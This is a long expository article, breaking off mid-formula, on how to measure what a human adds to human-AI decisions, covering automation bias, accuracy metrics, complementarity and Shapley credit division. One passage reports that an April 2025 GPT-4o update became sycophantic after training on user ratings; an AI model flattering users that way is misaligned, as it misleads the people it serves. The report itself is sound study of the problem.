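# Measuring the human contribution to the results of human-AI systems

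## Who decides: human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems

In a human-AI system, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) program work on the same task and together produce one result, such as a diagnosis, a loan decision or a judgment that a payment is fraudulent. Researchers usually score such a system by how often its results are right, but to measure the human contribution they have to find out how far the result depended on the person and whether it would have been better, worse or the same without that person. The answer depends largely on whether the person or the program makes the decision.

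*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a short position paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, compares two cases. In one, a program recommends videos. People correct it when it offers something inappropriate or, if they are hostile, deliberately feed it bad material. Either way, the program takes their input into account, optimises its own objective and picks the next video. In the other, a physician treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI program points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and that relieving it matters more, or she may say that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription.

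The two cases differ in who has authority over the outcome, although in both a person and a program exchange information and the program adjusts to what it receives. The recommender chooses the video even if the people correcting it disagree, while the physician decides what to prescribe and can reject the program's suggestion. Natarajan and colleagues add that she would still treat the patient without the program, though perhaps less efficiently or less well.

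They call the recommender a human-in-the-loop system, in which the AI makes the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice. The clinic is an AI-in-the-loop system, in which a person makes the decision and the AI supplies information, options or warnings. They complain that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really AI-in-the-loop. The idea is older than their paper. In 2019, Green and Chen used "algorithm-in-the-loop" in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* for settings such as bail and lending, where a model informs a person who then decides. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) used the newer phrase to argue that human control should be the default.

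### Where bias enters

Who has control also affects how a system goes wrong. Natarajan and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of the sources of bias. They first trace bias in human-in-the-loop systems to the data and the human experts who teach the model, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the model and its data. Later they write that AI-in-the-loop systems are also vulnerable to how people interpret the AI's output. The later account seems better, because a physician who misreads a correct warning adds an error that better training data would not remove. On this reading, human bias enters a human-in-the-loop system through people's input and an AI-in-the-loop system through their interpretation of its output.

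A well-known case of bias through input is the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift, alongside other changes made at the same time. Users therefore probably influenced the model's behaviour through their feedback, although none of them decided that it should flatter people.

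There is experimental evidence of bias in how people read AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the unmodified advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Experience protects people only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and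 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Because the effect of a wrong suggestion depended so much on the reader, nobody could have predicted the quality of the decisions from the quality of the AI's output alone.

### Decisions inside decisions

Natarajan and colleagues sort a dozen tasks into the two kinds. They class treatment planning as AI-in-the-loop because the AI generates candidate plans and a physician selects and adapts one. They class inventory management the same way, since the AI estimates stock levels and reorder points and a person decides what to buy. They class fraud detection as human-in-the-loop, with the AI flagging suspicious transactions and people confirming them.

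The fraud example fits both categories if the bank blocks a payment only after an analyst confirms the flag. The analyst would then decide every flagged case, and the AI would decide the cases it lets through. The system would be AI-in-the-loop for the few flagged payments and human-in-the-loop for the rest.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems are typically nested. Automation suits well-defined problems, while human judgment matters most when a problem hasn't been well defined or can't be. A narrow task within a domain therefore tends to be human-in-the-loop, and the broader task that contains it tends to be AI-in-the-loop. For example, general medical diagnosis needs a physician in charge, but the AI can be in charge of one step within it, checking for interactions between two drugs.

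Programming with AI agents shows the same nesting on a large scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The person is in charge of the project with the AI's help, while the AI is mostly in charge of individual files with the person's help. A model produced these percentages by reading the transcripts, listing the decisions and assigning each one to the user or to Claude. It gave every decision equal weight, although a choice of what to build may matter more than fifty choices of how to build it. Anyone measuring a human contribution therefore first has to say which decision they mean.

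*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) adds a third, "symbiotic" mode, in which the person and the AI share the decision. Its example is systems that learn to hand a case to a person when they are likely to get it wrong. But either the person or the AI still decides each case in such a system, so the two-way distinction can be applied case by case.

The term "human-in-the-loop" has a nearly opposite meaning elsewhere, which is a more serious source of confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human as in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and as on the loop when the process runs by itself but the person can stop or change it. By this definition, the physician with the steroid prescription is a human in the loop, but Natarajan and colleagues, whose terms the following sections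 use, would call her clinic an AI-in-the-loop system.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor, though they find the distinction that Natarajan and colleagues draw useful. They argue that the metaphor comes from robotics, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to the machine, and that deployed decision systems have no such return path. They also worry that "human in the loop" reassures people about a system without telling them what the human does in it. They urge readers who meet the phrase to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

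### Accuracy, precision and recall

The usual evidence about a decision system starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sets decisions against the truth. Suppose that a fraud detector checks 1,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Honest | 20 (false positives) | 930 (true negatives) |

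Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 40 / 60, or about 67%. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the detector catches, 40 / 50, or 80%. People report more than one of these figures because each can be misleading on its own. A detector that never flagged anything would have 95% accuracy on these payments but zero recall.

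The arithmetic is the same whoever made the decisions. The four cells can be filled in from the program's flags, from the verdicts of an analyst who never saw the flags, or from the verdicts of an analyst who did. Natarajan and colleagues hold that scores of this kind suit human-in-the-loop systems much better than AI-in-the-loop ones, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic and needs a separate argument.

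### Human alone, AI alone, team

Filling in the matrix three times gives the three conditions on which most research in this field relies: the human alone (the person without the AI), the AI alone (the AI without the person) and the team (both together). In a large review of experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe one that shows why all three matter. The same design, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, served for several tasks. Two of them gave these accuracies:

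| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The marginal human contribution is the difference between the team's performance and that of the AI alone. It was positive for the bird images, where the team beat the AI by 17 percentage points, and negative for the hotel reviews, where the team did 4 points worse than the AI. Comparing the team only with the human alone would miss this loss, because the team beat the human on both tasks, and by more on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the bird images (9 points).

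Most experiments don't measure how the AI performs alone, so they can't show how much the person adds to its results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it, from 420 papers. Only 171 of the comparisons (about 9%) included a measurement of the AI alone.

Each of these comparisons relies on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same case without the human or without the AI. Nobody can observe a case both ways. The AI's own answer is often easy to recover, because one can run the program again on a stored case. It is harder to recover what a person would have decided without the AI. Once a physician has seen the warning about diabetes, her judgment without it is lost unless someone recorded it beforehand.

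The usual remedy is to assign cases to groups at random and compare the groups. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must either demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. A scoring tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly selected group. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and 24.5% of the 948 where it was shown. Because the cases were assigned at random, the gap of 5.6 points estimates how much seeing the recommendation increased agreement with it. The gap does not identify which hearings would have gone differently or show whether the extra agreement made the decisions any better. To judge that, one would also need to know what arrested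 people who had to post cash bail would have done if released on a signature.

### Three meanings of "contribution"

People who ask what the human contributed may mean any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be wrong for another.

Evaluators may want to know whether the person improved the result. Comparing the quality of the team's result with the quality of the result the AI produces alone addresses this directly. The difference can be positive, zero or negative.

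They may instead be asking whether the person determined the result. A useful test from Baum and Laux is to remove the person and see whether the process still yields a decision. If it doesn't, the person counts as necessary. But a clerk who must sign every recommendation before it takes effect, and who signs them all unread, is necessary to every decision in this sense without having changed any. A stricter test, which the clerk fails, would be whether the decision would have had different content without the person. Neither test measures whether the person improved the result. The participants who judged hotel reviews changed some of the AI's answers, on balance for the worse. People can also improve results without determining any of them, as when volunteers label examples for the video recommender but never choose a video.

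The distinction also matters legally. Wilson and colleagues point out that certain rights under the European Union's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may therefore benefit from having a person in the process, whatever that person does.

Whether the person deserves credit is a moral and sometimes a legal question, which subtracting the AI's score from the team's cannot settle. Suppose two physicians receive the same correct warning and change the same prescription, but one first reviews the patient's record and considers the alternatives, while the other clicks "accept". Both teams get the same result and differ from the AI alone by the same amount, yet most people would give the careful physician more credit. Baum and Laux make a related observation about a supervisor who watches a process closely and rightly leaves it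 alone. The supervisor's attention does not change that output, but the supervisor would have intervened if the output had been defective. Judging credit therefore requires evidence of what the person knew, did and was prepared to do, most of which is missing from the final decision.

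## Why accuracy, precision and recall do not show what the expert added

Natarajan and colleagues think the way to evaluate a system depends on who is in charge. Where a physician decides, they regard the program as an intervention in her work. Evaluators should then ask what the intervention changed, which a score for the program's answers doesn't measure. They accept that accuracy, precision and recall still help people understand the AI part of such a system, but they would give much more weight to the effect on the person at its centre and to goals such as better health. They recommend outcome measures and ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a system and see how the results change. They consider ablation studies useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones.

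They call theirs a "blue sky" paper, and it contains no experiment and no formula for the expert's contribution. They claim that performance scores suit one kind of system and not the other, and they cite *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) in support. *From algorithms to action* argues that a model can predict patients' outcomes accurately and still lead to worse treatment. This argument is about the model's effect on patients and does not show how much the physician adds.

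The call for ablation studies also needs to specify what to remove. Natarajan and colleagues seem to mean the AI, since they ask whether an AI system is necessary in a task that people already perform. To measure the human contribution, researchers have to remove the person instead.

A performance score can fail to show the expert's contribution for three reasons. It may measure only the AI's advice, even though a person makes the decision. It may measure the decision without showing how much of the result came from the person and how much from the AI. Or the answers counted as correct may leave out what the expert was there to provide.

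### Scoring the advice instead of the decision

Machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate programs on their own. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three, with a share above 50%. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for a video recommender, because the program's answer is the decision. In the clinic, it measures only the program's advice, which the physician may reject when it is right or follow when it is wrong.

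*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate if the person uses its advice poorly. In the model, the benefit of assistance depends on the AI's accuracy, on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and on how the person combines the two. An ideally rational person with AI advice is never less accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Real people, however, may trust the AI too much or too little, or count overlapping evidence twice. For example, a physician may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation although both have looked at the same scan.

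Many researchers score the human-AI team's final decision, but even a perfectly measured team score does not show how much the human and the AI each contributed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for human-AI teams, particularly in diagnosis. The studies usually measured short-term performance on a task and rarely measured what happened to patients.

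### The same score with different contributions

Suppose a physician and an AI program examine the same 1,000 scans and say whether each shows a fracture. The physician first records her own answer, then sees the program's answer and makes the final decision. When the two agree, she keeps the shared answer.

| First answers | Cases | What the physician does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
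| Both right | 700 | Keeps the shared answer | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | Adopts the AI's answer on 120 | 120 |
| Only the human right | 100 | Keeps her own answer on 70 | 70 |
| Neither right | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 890 |

Working alone, the AI is right on 850 cases (700 + 150), or 85%, and the human is right on 800 (700 + 100), or 80%. The team is right on 89%, so the marginal human contribution is 4 percentage points.

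A second hospital has a better program, which is right on 89% of the scans by itself. The physician there would also score 80% alone, but she accepts every answer the program gives, so the team scores 89% and her contribution is zero.

Precision and recall do not help to tell the two hospitals apart. If half of the scans show a fracture, and each team's 110 errors are 55 missed fractures and 55 false alarms, both teams have the same confusion matrix, with 445 true positives, 55 false negatives, 55 false positives and 445 true negatives. Precision and recall are then both 445 / 500, or 89%, the same as accuracy. If the errors were split less evenly, the three figures would differ, but evaluators would still calculate them from the final decisions, which do not show the AI's original answers.

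| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy, precision and recall | 89% | 89% |
| Human alone | 80% | 80% |
| AI alone | 85% | 89% |
| Team minus human alone | 9 points | 9 points |
| Team minus AI alone (marginal human contribution) | 4 points | 0 points |

If we know only that a team scores 89%, the AI alone might have scored anything from 0% to 100%, so the human contribution could be anything from plus 89 points to minus 11. If the program had scored 93% by itself, the same matrix would mean that the physician had lowered the score by 4 points.

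The row for the team minus the human alone gives the comparison that some critics of AI-only scores recommend. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that pit an AI against people, and would ask how much more effectively people can reach a goal with the AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* makes a similar case in medicine, arguing that the useful question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. This comparison is a good way to find out whether the AI is worth having. It does not show what the physician added, because the difference is 9 points in both hospitals even though only one physician improved on her program's results.

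The figures for the first hospital are invented but realistic. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with three tasks. On one, people alone scored 81.5%, the AI alone 84.0% and human-AI teams 88.9%, so the people added 4.9 points to the AI's score.

Even the 4 points in the example are a net figure. The physician overruled the program on 100 scans. She was right on 70 and wrong on the other 30, where the program had the correct answer. A physician who overruled it on only 40 scans and was right every time would also contribute 4 points, though she would be a much better judge of when to disagree.

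Human-in-the-loop systems have the same problem, which weakens the contrast that Natarajan and colleagues draw. The accuracy of a video recommender doesn't show how much the people who corrected it contributed. To find out, someone would have to retrain it without their corrections. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) reports a similar test of an accounting program that sorts financial transactions into categories. Bookkeepers confirm or correct the program's choices, and their corrections help to train it. Retraining it without a group of "rubber-stamp" reviewers changed the share of its choices that bookkeepers confirmed by only 0.31 percentage points. The program's accuracy could not have shown that this group had apparently contributed almost nothing to its training.

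Still, the gap matters more when a person makes the final decision. Users of a recommender system mainly want to know whether it chooses well, which a score can measure. A hospital that gives a physician the final say usually relies on her to catch the program's mistakes, so it needs to know whether she does.

### What the labels leave out

To score a decision, researchers need a label, a recorded answer that they treat as correct. The label is often only a stand-in for what the expert cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that predict the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, or re-arrest in place of reoffending. Some labels are also missing, because the decision determines which outcomes people see.

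A score can reflect some of what an expert knows and the program doesn't. If a physician has a new test result that never reached the program, and it helps her predict the recorded outcome, she will get more cases right and the team's accuracy will rise. But the score doesn't reflect her knowledge when it bears on the goal but not on the label. Suppose a prescription for the diabetic patient with the injured knee counts as correct if the patient's blood sugar stays under control. A physician who knowingly accepts some rise in blood sugar to relieve acute pain is then counted as wrong, even if the patient would have made the same choice.

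Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, which asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. The test also applies to the human contribution. With a perfect model, the AI alone would score 100%, every departure from its advice would count as a mistake, and the human contribution could never be above zero. If physicians would sometimes still have good reason to overrule such a model, the label leaves out part of what they contribute.

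Most laboratory research avoids this problem by design. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most published between 2018 and 2022. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as the true goal and assumed that the person and the AI saw the same information and that the decision did not affect the outcome. Participants in such experiments have no private knowledge to add and no goals beyond the label, so a small human contribution in these experiments doesn't imply a small one in a clinic or a court.

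The label may also be right while the score gives errors the wrong weight. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each. Flores and colleagues put this precisely. Let *c*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of a false positive, and 1 − *c* the weight of a false negative. The average cost of the errors is

R = *c* × (false positives / all cases) + (1 − *c*) × (false negatives / all cases).

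If *c* is one half, R is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Anyone who ranks decision makers by accuracy therefore gives the two kinds of error equal weight, perhaps without meaning to.

The choice of weights can reverse the sign of a human contribution. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) compare hypothetical tests for a cancer that 2,000 of 10,000 patients have. One test leads to 5,000 biopsies and finds 1,800 of the cancers. A more sensitive test leads to 5,900 biopsies and finds 1,900. Assel and Vickers prefer the more sensitive test because it needs nine extra biopsies for each extra cancer it finds, and they suppose that clinicians would accept up to ten.

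Now suppose that the first test's results are an AI's recommendations, and that a physician who worries about missed cancers changes them until they match the second test's. Accuracy falls from 66% to 59%. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that many researchers report, falls from 51% to 48%. By either measure, the physician has done harm. Assel and Vickers favour a different measure, called net benefit:

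Net benefit = (true positives / all cases) − (false positives / all cases) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the lowest probability of cancer at which a clinician would order a biopsy. If *p* is 10%, one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. The physician's changes then raise net benefit by about 0.0011, equivalent to finding 11 more cancers among the 10,000 patients without any more unnecessary biopsies. This small gain becomes a loss if *p* is above about 11%. The physician's contribution therefore depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are judged to be as bad as one missed cancer. Someone should make that judgment before seeing the results, since an expert who could choose *p* afterwards could defend almost any override.

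Some goals are harder to put into a formula. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, cautions that judging teams on accuracy alone may encourage unfair decisions. Natarajan and colleagues list fairness among the considerations that nobody can fully quantify. A person who accepts slightly lower accuracy to treat two groups of prisoners more equally may be contributing something, but a single score for all the cases would show only the drop in accuracy.

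### When team accuracy is enough

Many evaluators don't need to know who contributed what. Suppose a third hospital can buy either of the two systems from the scan example, including its physician's services, at the same price. Both are right on 89% of scans and make the same kinds of error, so the hospital has no reason to care who supplied the correct answers. This applies to AI-in-the-loop systems as much as to any others, provided that the score is for the final decisions and weighs errors sensibly. Natarajan and colleagues go too far if they mean that performance scores are useless where a person decides.

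The hospital needs to know the human contribution when it considers changing part of the system. Removing the physician from the first system would lose 40 correct decisions per 1,000, while removing her from the second would lose none. The figure also matters when the hospital decides where to use its physicians' time or whether to train them differently.

However, a contribution of zero isn't necessarily a fault in the system. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that no team can do better than an AI that never makes a mistake. A person who defers to such an AI can still be part of a reliable process. Ferrario et al. also object to treating a gain in accuracy as good no matter what it takes, since it may require long deliberation, extra training or constant monitoring.

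A more worrying reply is that a measure designed to give people credit could overstate their contribution. Natarajan and colleagues describe the expert as an active participant who significantly influences performance. That may well be true of their physician, but it needs to be checked for each system, and influence can be harmful, as it was in the hotel-review experiment. Natarajan and colleagues would also have evaluators assess how explainable and interactive a system is, but a system could do well on both while its user added nothing.

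Sinha and Pandey show how badly such a measure can go wrong. They first tried to identify expert bookkeepers from behaviour alone, with a score that rewarded moderate speed, consistency and few changes of mind. They then split the reviewers who seldom revised their own decisions into two groups by how many of their corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer overturned them. In the better group 99.2% of corrections survived, and in the worse group 5.2%, but the worse group scored higher, at 76.2 against 70.1.

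The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is less striking than it looks because the researchers used survival to form the groups. Survival also doesn't prove that a correction is right, since a wrong one survives if nobody challenges it. About 99% of all corrections survived, so the worse group can have made only a small share of them. Even so, the score was supposed to identify the experts, and it ranked the worse group above the better one.

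### What a good measure must do

These cases suggest seven tests for any measure of the human contribution.

1. It should rest on a comparison between the decisions that people took with the AI and those that the AI would have produced without them, on the same cases or on comparable ones. Without that comparison the two hospitals look alike.

2. It must be able to come out at zero or below. The number of edits, overrides or hours worked can't be negative, so none of these can reveal that a person did harm. A scheme that always awards the person some share of the credit has the same defect.

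3. It should not rise merely because a person does more. If the physician in the first hospital had overruled the program on another 50 scans where it was right, she would have looked more independent and the team would have done worse than the program alone.

4. Its labels and its weights for errors should match the purpose of the decision, and evaluators should settle them in advance. Where an important goal has no label, they should say so and not count its absence as a human failure.

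5. It should report gains and losses separately. The first physician's 4 points consist of 70 rescued decisions and 30 spoiled ones, and training might reduce the second number without touching the first. Evaluators should also break the result down by the people whom the decisions affect. The same 4 points could be a gain of 10 points for one half of the patients and a loss of 2 for the other half.

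6. It needs a margin of error. If the 1,000 scans are a random sample, the 95% interval around the first physician's 4 points runs from roughly 2 to 6. With 100 scans in the same proportions it would run from about minus 2 to plus 10, and nobody could be confident that she had helped. Real studies are often in that position. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, the odds of success for physicians with AI were 1.24 times those of the AI alone, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44. The physicians might have added a lot, added nothing or done considerable harm.

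7. It should specify whose contribution it measures and how those people worked with the AI. Sinha and Pandey's accounting program learns from what is in effect a majority vote among the reviewers of similar transactions, so removing one reviewer rarely changes anything, however good that reviewer is. The contribution of a whole group can still be measurable. The way of working matters because the same gain can come from different kinds of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on AI research tasks, gives an example. If the people in a mixed team mostly check the AI's work, an advantage over the AI alone is evidence that their oversight improves it. If they and the AI work on separate parts of the task, the same advantage is no evidence about oversight.

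## Comparing the team with each member alone, and dividing the credit

Write *H* for the accuracy of the human alone, *A* for that of the AI alone and *T* for that of the team, all on the same cases. In the first hospital from the scan example, *H* is 80%, *A* is 85% and *T* is 89%. The with-and-without measures are then simple differences:

| Quantity | Formula | First hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal human contribution | *T* − *A* | 89 − 85 = 4 points |
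| Augmentation (gain over the human alone) | *T* − *H* | 89 − 80 = 9 points |
| Complementarity (gain over the better member) | *T* − max(*H*, *A*) | 89 − 85 = 4 points |

Complementarity is always the smaller of the other two differences. It equals the marginal human contribution when the AI is the better member, as here, but is smaller than that contribution when the human is better. If a physician scores 90% alone, her program 70% and the two together 85%, she adds 15 points to the program's score, but there is no complementarity, because she would have done better without the program.

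Oracle selection is the score an imaginary team would get by taking the right answer whenever either member has it. In the first hospital, at least one member is right on 700 + 150 + 100 = 950 scans, so oracle selection is 95%. No team that only chooses between its members' answers can do better. The better member scores 85%, which leaves 10 points to gain, and the physician gained 4 of them, or 40%. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, draw the same distinction between the potential for complementarity and the effect a team achieves.

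Luck makes the 95% ceiling somewhat too high. If a coin replaced the physician, it would be right on about half of the program's 150 errors, and oracle selection would score about 92.5%, although nobody could know which flips to follow. The 40% may therefore understate how well the physician used her knowledge.

### Dividing the credit

The human's marginal contribution of 4 points and the AI's of 9 add up to 13, far short of the team's 89. Most of the shortfall comes from the 700 scans on which both members were right from the start. If either member is removed, the other still gives the right answer, so neither marginal contribution includes these scans. Dividing the whole score between the members therefore requires deciding who gets the credit for them.

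The standard method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, explain the Shapley value by imagining that the members join the team one at a time. Each member's share is the amount by which the score rises when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Two members can join in only two orders. The calculation also needs a baseline, the score with neither of them present. If that is a coin flip, the baseline is 50%:

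| Order of joining | Human adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, then AI | 80 − 50 = 30 | 89 − 80 = 9 |
| AI first, then human | 89 − 85 = 4 | 85 − 50 = 35 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 22 |

The shares add up to 39 points, the team's total gain over the coin. If the baseline is zero, the human gets (80 + 4) / 2 = 42 points and the AI gets (85 + 9) / 2 = 47, for a total of 89.

Only this division satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total gain. Under nullity, a member who never changes the score gets nothing. Under symmetry, members who always change the score by the same amount get equal shares. Under additivity, if a score is the sum of two parts, each member's share is the sum of that member's shares in the parts.

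They allow only one way to divide the gain over the coin, which has three parts. The human alone adds 30 points and the AI alone adds 35, but together the two add only 39, so the third part is a correction of −26 for their overlap. The AI makes no difference to the first part, so the human gets all 30 points. By the same reasoning, the AI gets all 35. The correction applies only when both are present and affects them equally, so each gets −13. The human's total is therefore 30 − 13 = 17 points, and the AI's is 35 − 13 = 22.

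In general, with baseline *b*,

human's share = (*T* − *b* + *H* − *A*) / 2, and AI's share = (*T* − *b* + *A* − *H*) / 2.

Lowering the baseline from 50 to zero adds 50 points to the credit being divided, and each member gets half of them, whatever their abilities. The AI stays 5 points ahead, but the human's part of the total rises from 44% to 47%. Mase and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the value of every possible team, including the empty one, changes nobody's share. Here the shares change because only the empty team's value changes.

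The right baseline depends on what would happen if neither member were there. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (Goala, Goswami and Borkotokey, 2025) models a firm with two workers and sets the empty team's output to zero, because the firm's machine makes nothing by itself. A diagnosis has no such natural zero. If only one scan in ten showed a fracture, always answering "no fracture" would be right on 90% of scans. With that baseline and the same three accuracies, the physician's share would be −3 points.

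A more serious problem is that the Shapley value can give credit to a person who contributed nothing or did harm. The physician in the second hospital accepts every answer her program gives, so she adds nothing to its score. With a coin flip as the baseline, she still gets (89 − 50 + 80 − 89) / 2 = 15 points, because she could have done well alone. The people in the hotel-review experiment lowered the AI's score by 4 points, but their Shapley share is half a point with a baseline of 50% and 25.5 points with a baseline of zero.

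*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to train groups of AI agents, treats a negative value as a sign that an agent makes the group perform worse. A positive value, however, doesn't show that a member made the group perform better. In a team of one human and one AI, the human's value is negative only if adding the human lowers the AI's score by more than the human alone scores above the baseline.

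In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove that when a creator can reach a result in several ways, some of which rely on other people's work, credit that satisfies efficiency and additivity can depend only on the way she chose. Suppose she can use a poor method of her own, worth 0.1, or somebody else's good method, worth 1. Credit that also satisfies nullity gives her 0.1 for the poor method and nothing for the good one, so she gets more credit for choosing the poor one. A physician paid by such a rule would earn more for a mediocre diagnosis of her own than for passing on a better one from the program.

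Doron-Arad and Mossel show that one can avoid this by giving up additivity, for example by splitting the value equally among everyone who could have contributed under any of the methods. But equal shares don't measure how much each person contributed. Their model also assumes that an extra member never lowers a team's value, which rules out harmful contributions. Evaluators who have to divide a total may find the Shapley value useful because it does so consistently, but *T* − *A* is better for finding out whether the person improved the result.

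### When a team can beat both its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition for complementarity that needs almost no assumptions. They sort cases by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. To compare the team with the AI, one can ignore the cases that both got right and those that both got wrong. What remains is

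The difference between the team's accuracy and the AI's accuracy, *T* − *A*, equals the share of cases where the team is right and the AI is wrong, minus the share where the AI is right and the team is wrong.

If the team always keeps an answer on which its members agree, it can differ from the AI only when the human overrules the AI. At the first hospital, 70 overrides were good and 30 were bad, so the team scored 4 points higher than the AI alone. Similarly, the team can differ from the human only when the human gives up their own answer for the AI's. This helped in 120 cases and hurt in 30, so the team got 90 more cases right than the human alone, a gain of 9 points. Complementarity requires both differences to be positive.

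This bookkeeping can't predict which teams will succeed, but it helps explain why some fail. Campagner and colleagues apply it to seven clinical studies in which people first answered alone and then saw the output of a real or simulated AI. In the table, a good override means the person kept a right answer against wrong advice, and a bad override means the person kept a wrong answer against right advice. The last column is calculated from the unrounded counts, including the few cases in which people abandoned an answer they shared with the AI.

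| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Good overrides | Bad overrides | *T* − *A* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | −3.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | +10.4 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | −0.5 |
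| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | +4.3 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | +7.3 |

The team beat the human alone in all seven studies but did worse than the AI alone in four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

The counts suggest instead that people overruled the AI too often. In the bleeding study, people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 410 of 485 cases, or 85%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched in only 376 of 1,025 cases, or 37%. In all four failures, people resisted wrong advice at least 84% of the time and accepted advice that would have corrected them at most 41% of the time. Overruling the AI lost more correct answers where the AI was stronger, because there were more cases in which only the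 AI was right.

The colitis study shows that a team can succeed without relying on the AI appropriately. Participants accepted the AI's correction in only 34% of the cases where they needed it, but they started out more accurate than the AI, so ignoring it did less harm.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask what has to vary between cases for a team to beat both members. They sort cases into types, such as clear and blurred images, and give the human and the AI an average loss, or size of error, on each type. They make two assumptions. The team's loss on a type depends only on the two members' losses on it, and it lies somewhere between them. The team's loss on each type is therefore a weighted average,

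team's loss = *w* × human's loss + (1 − *w*) × AI's loss,

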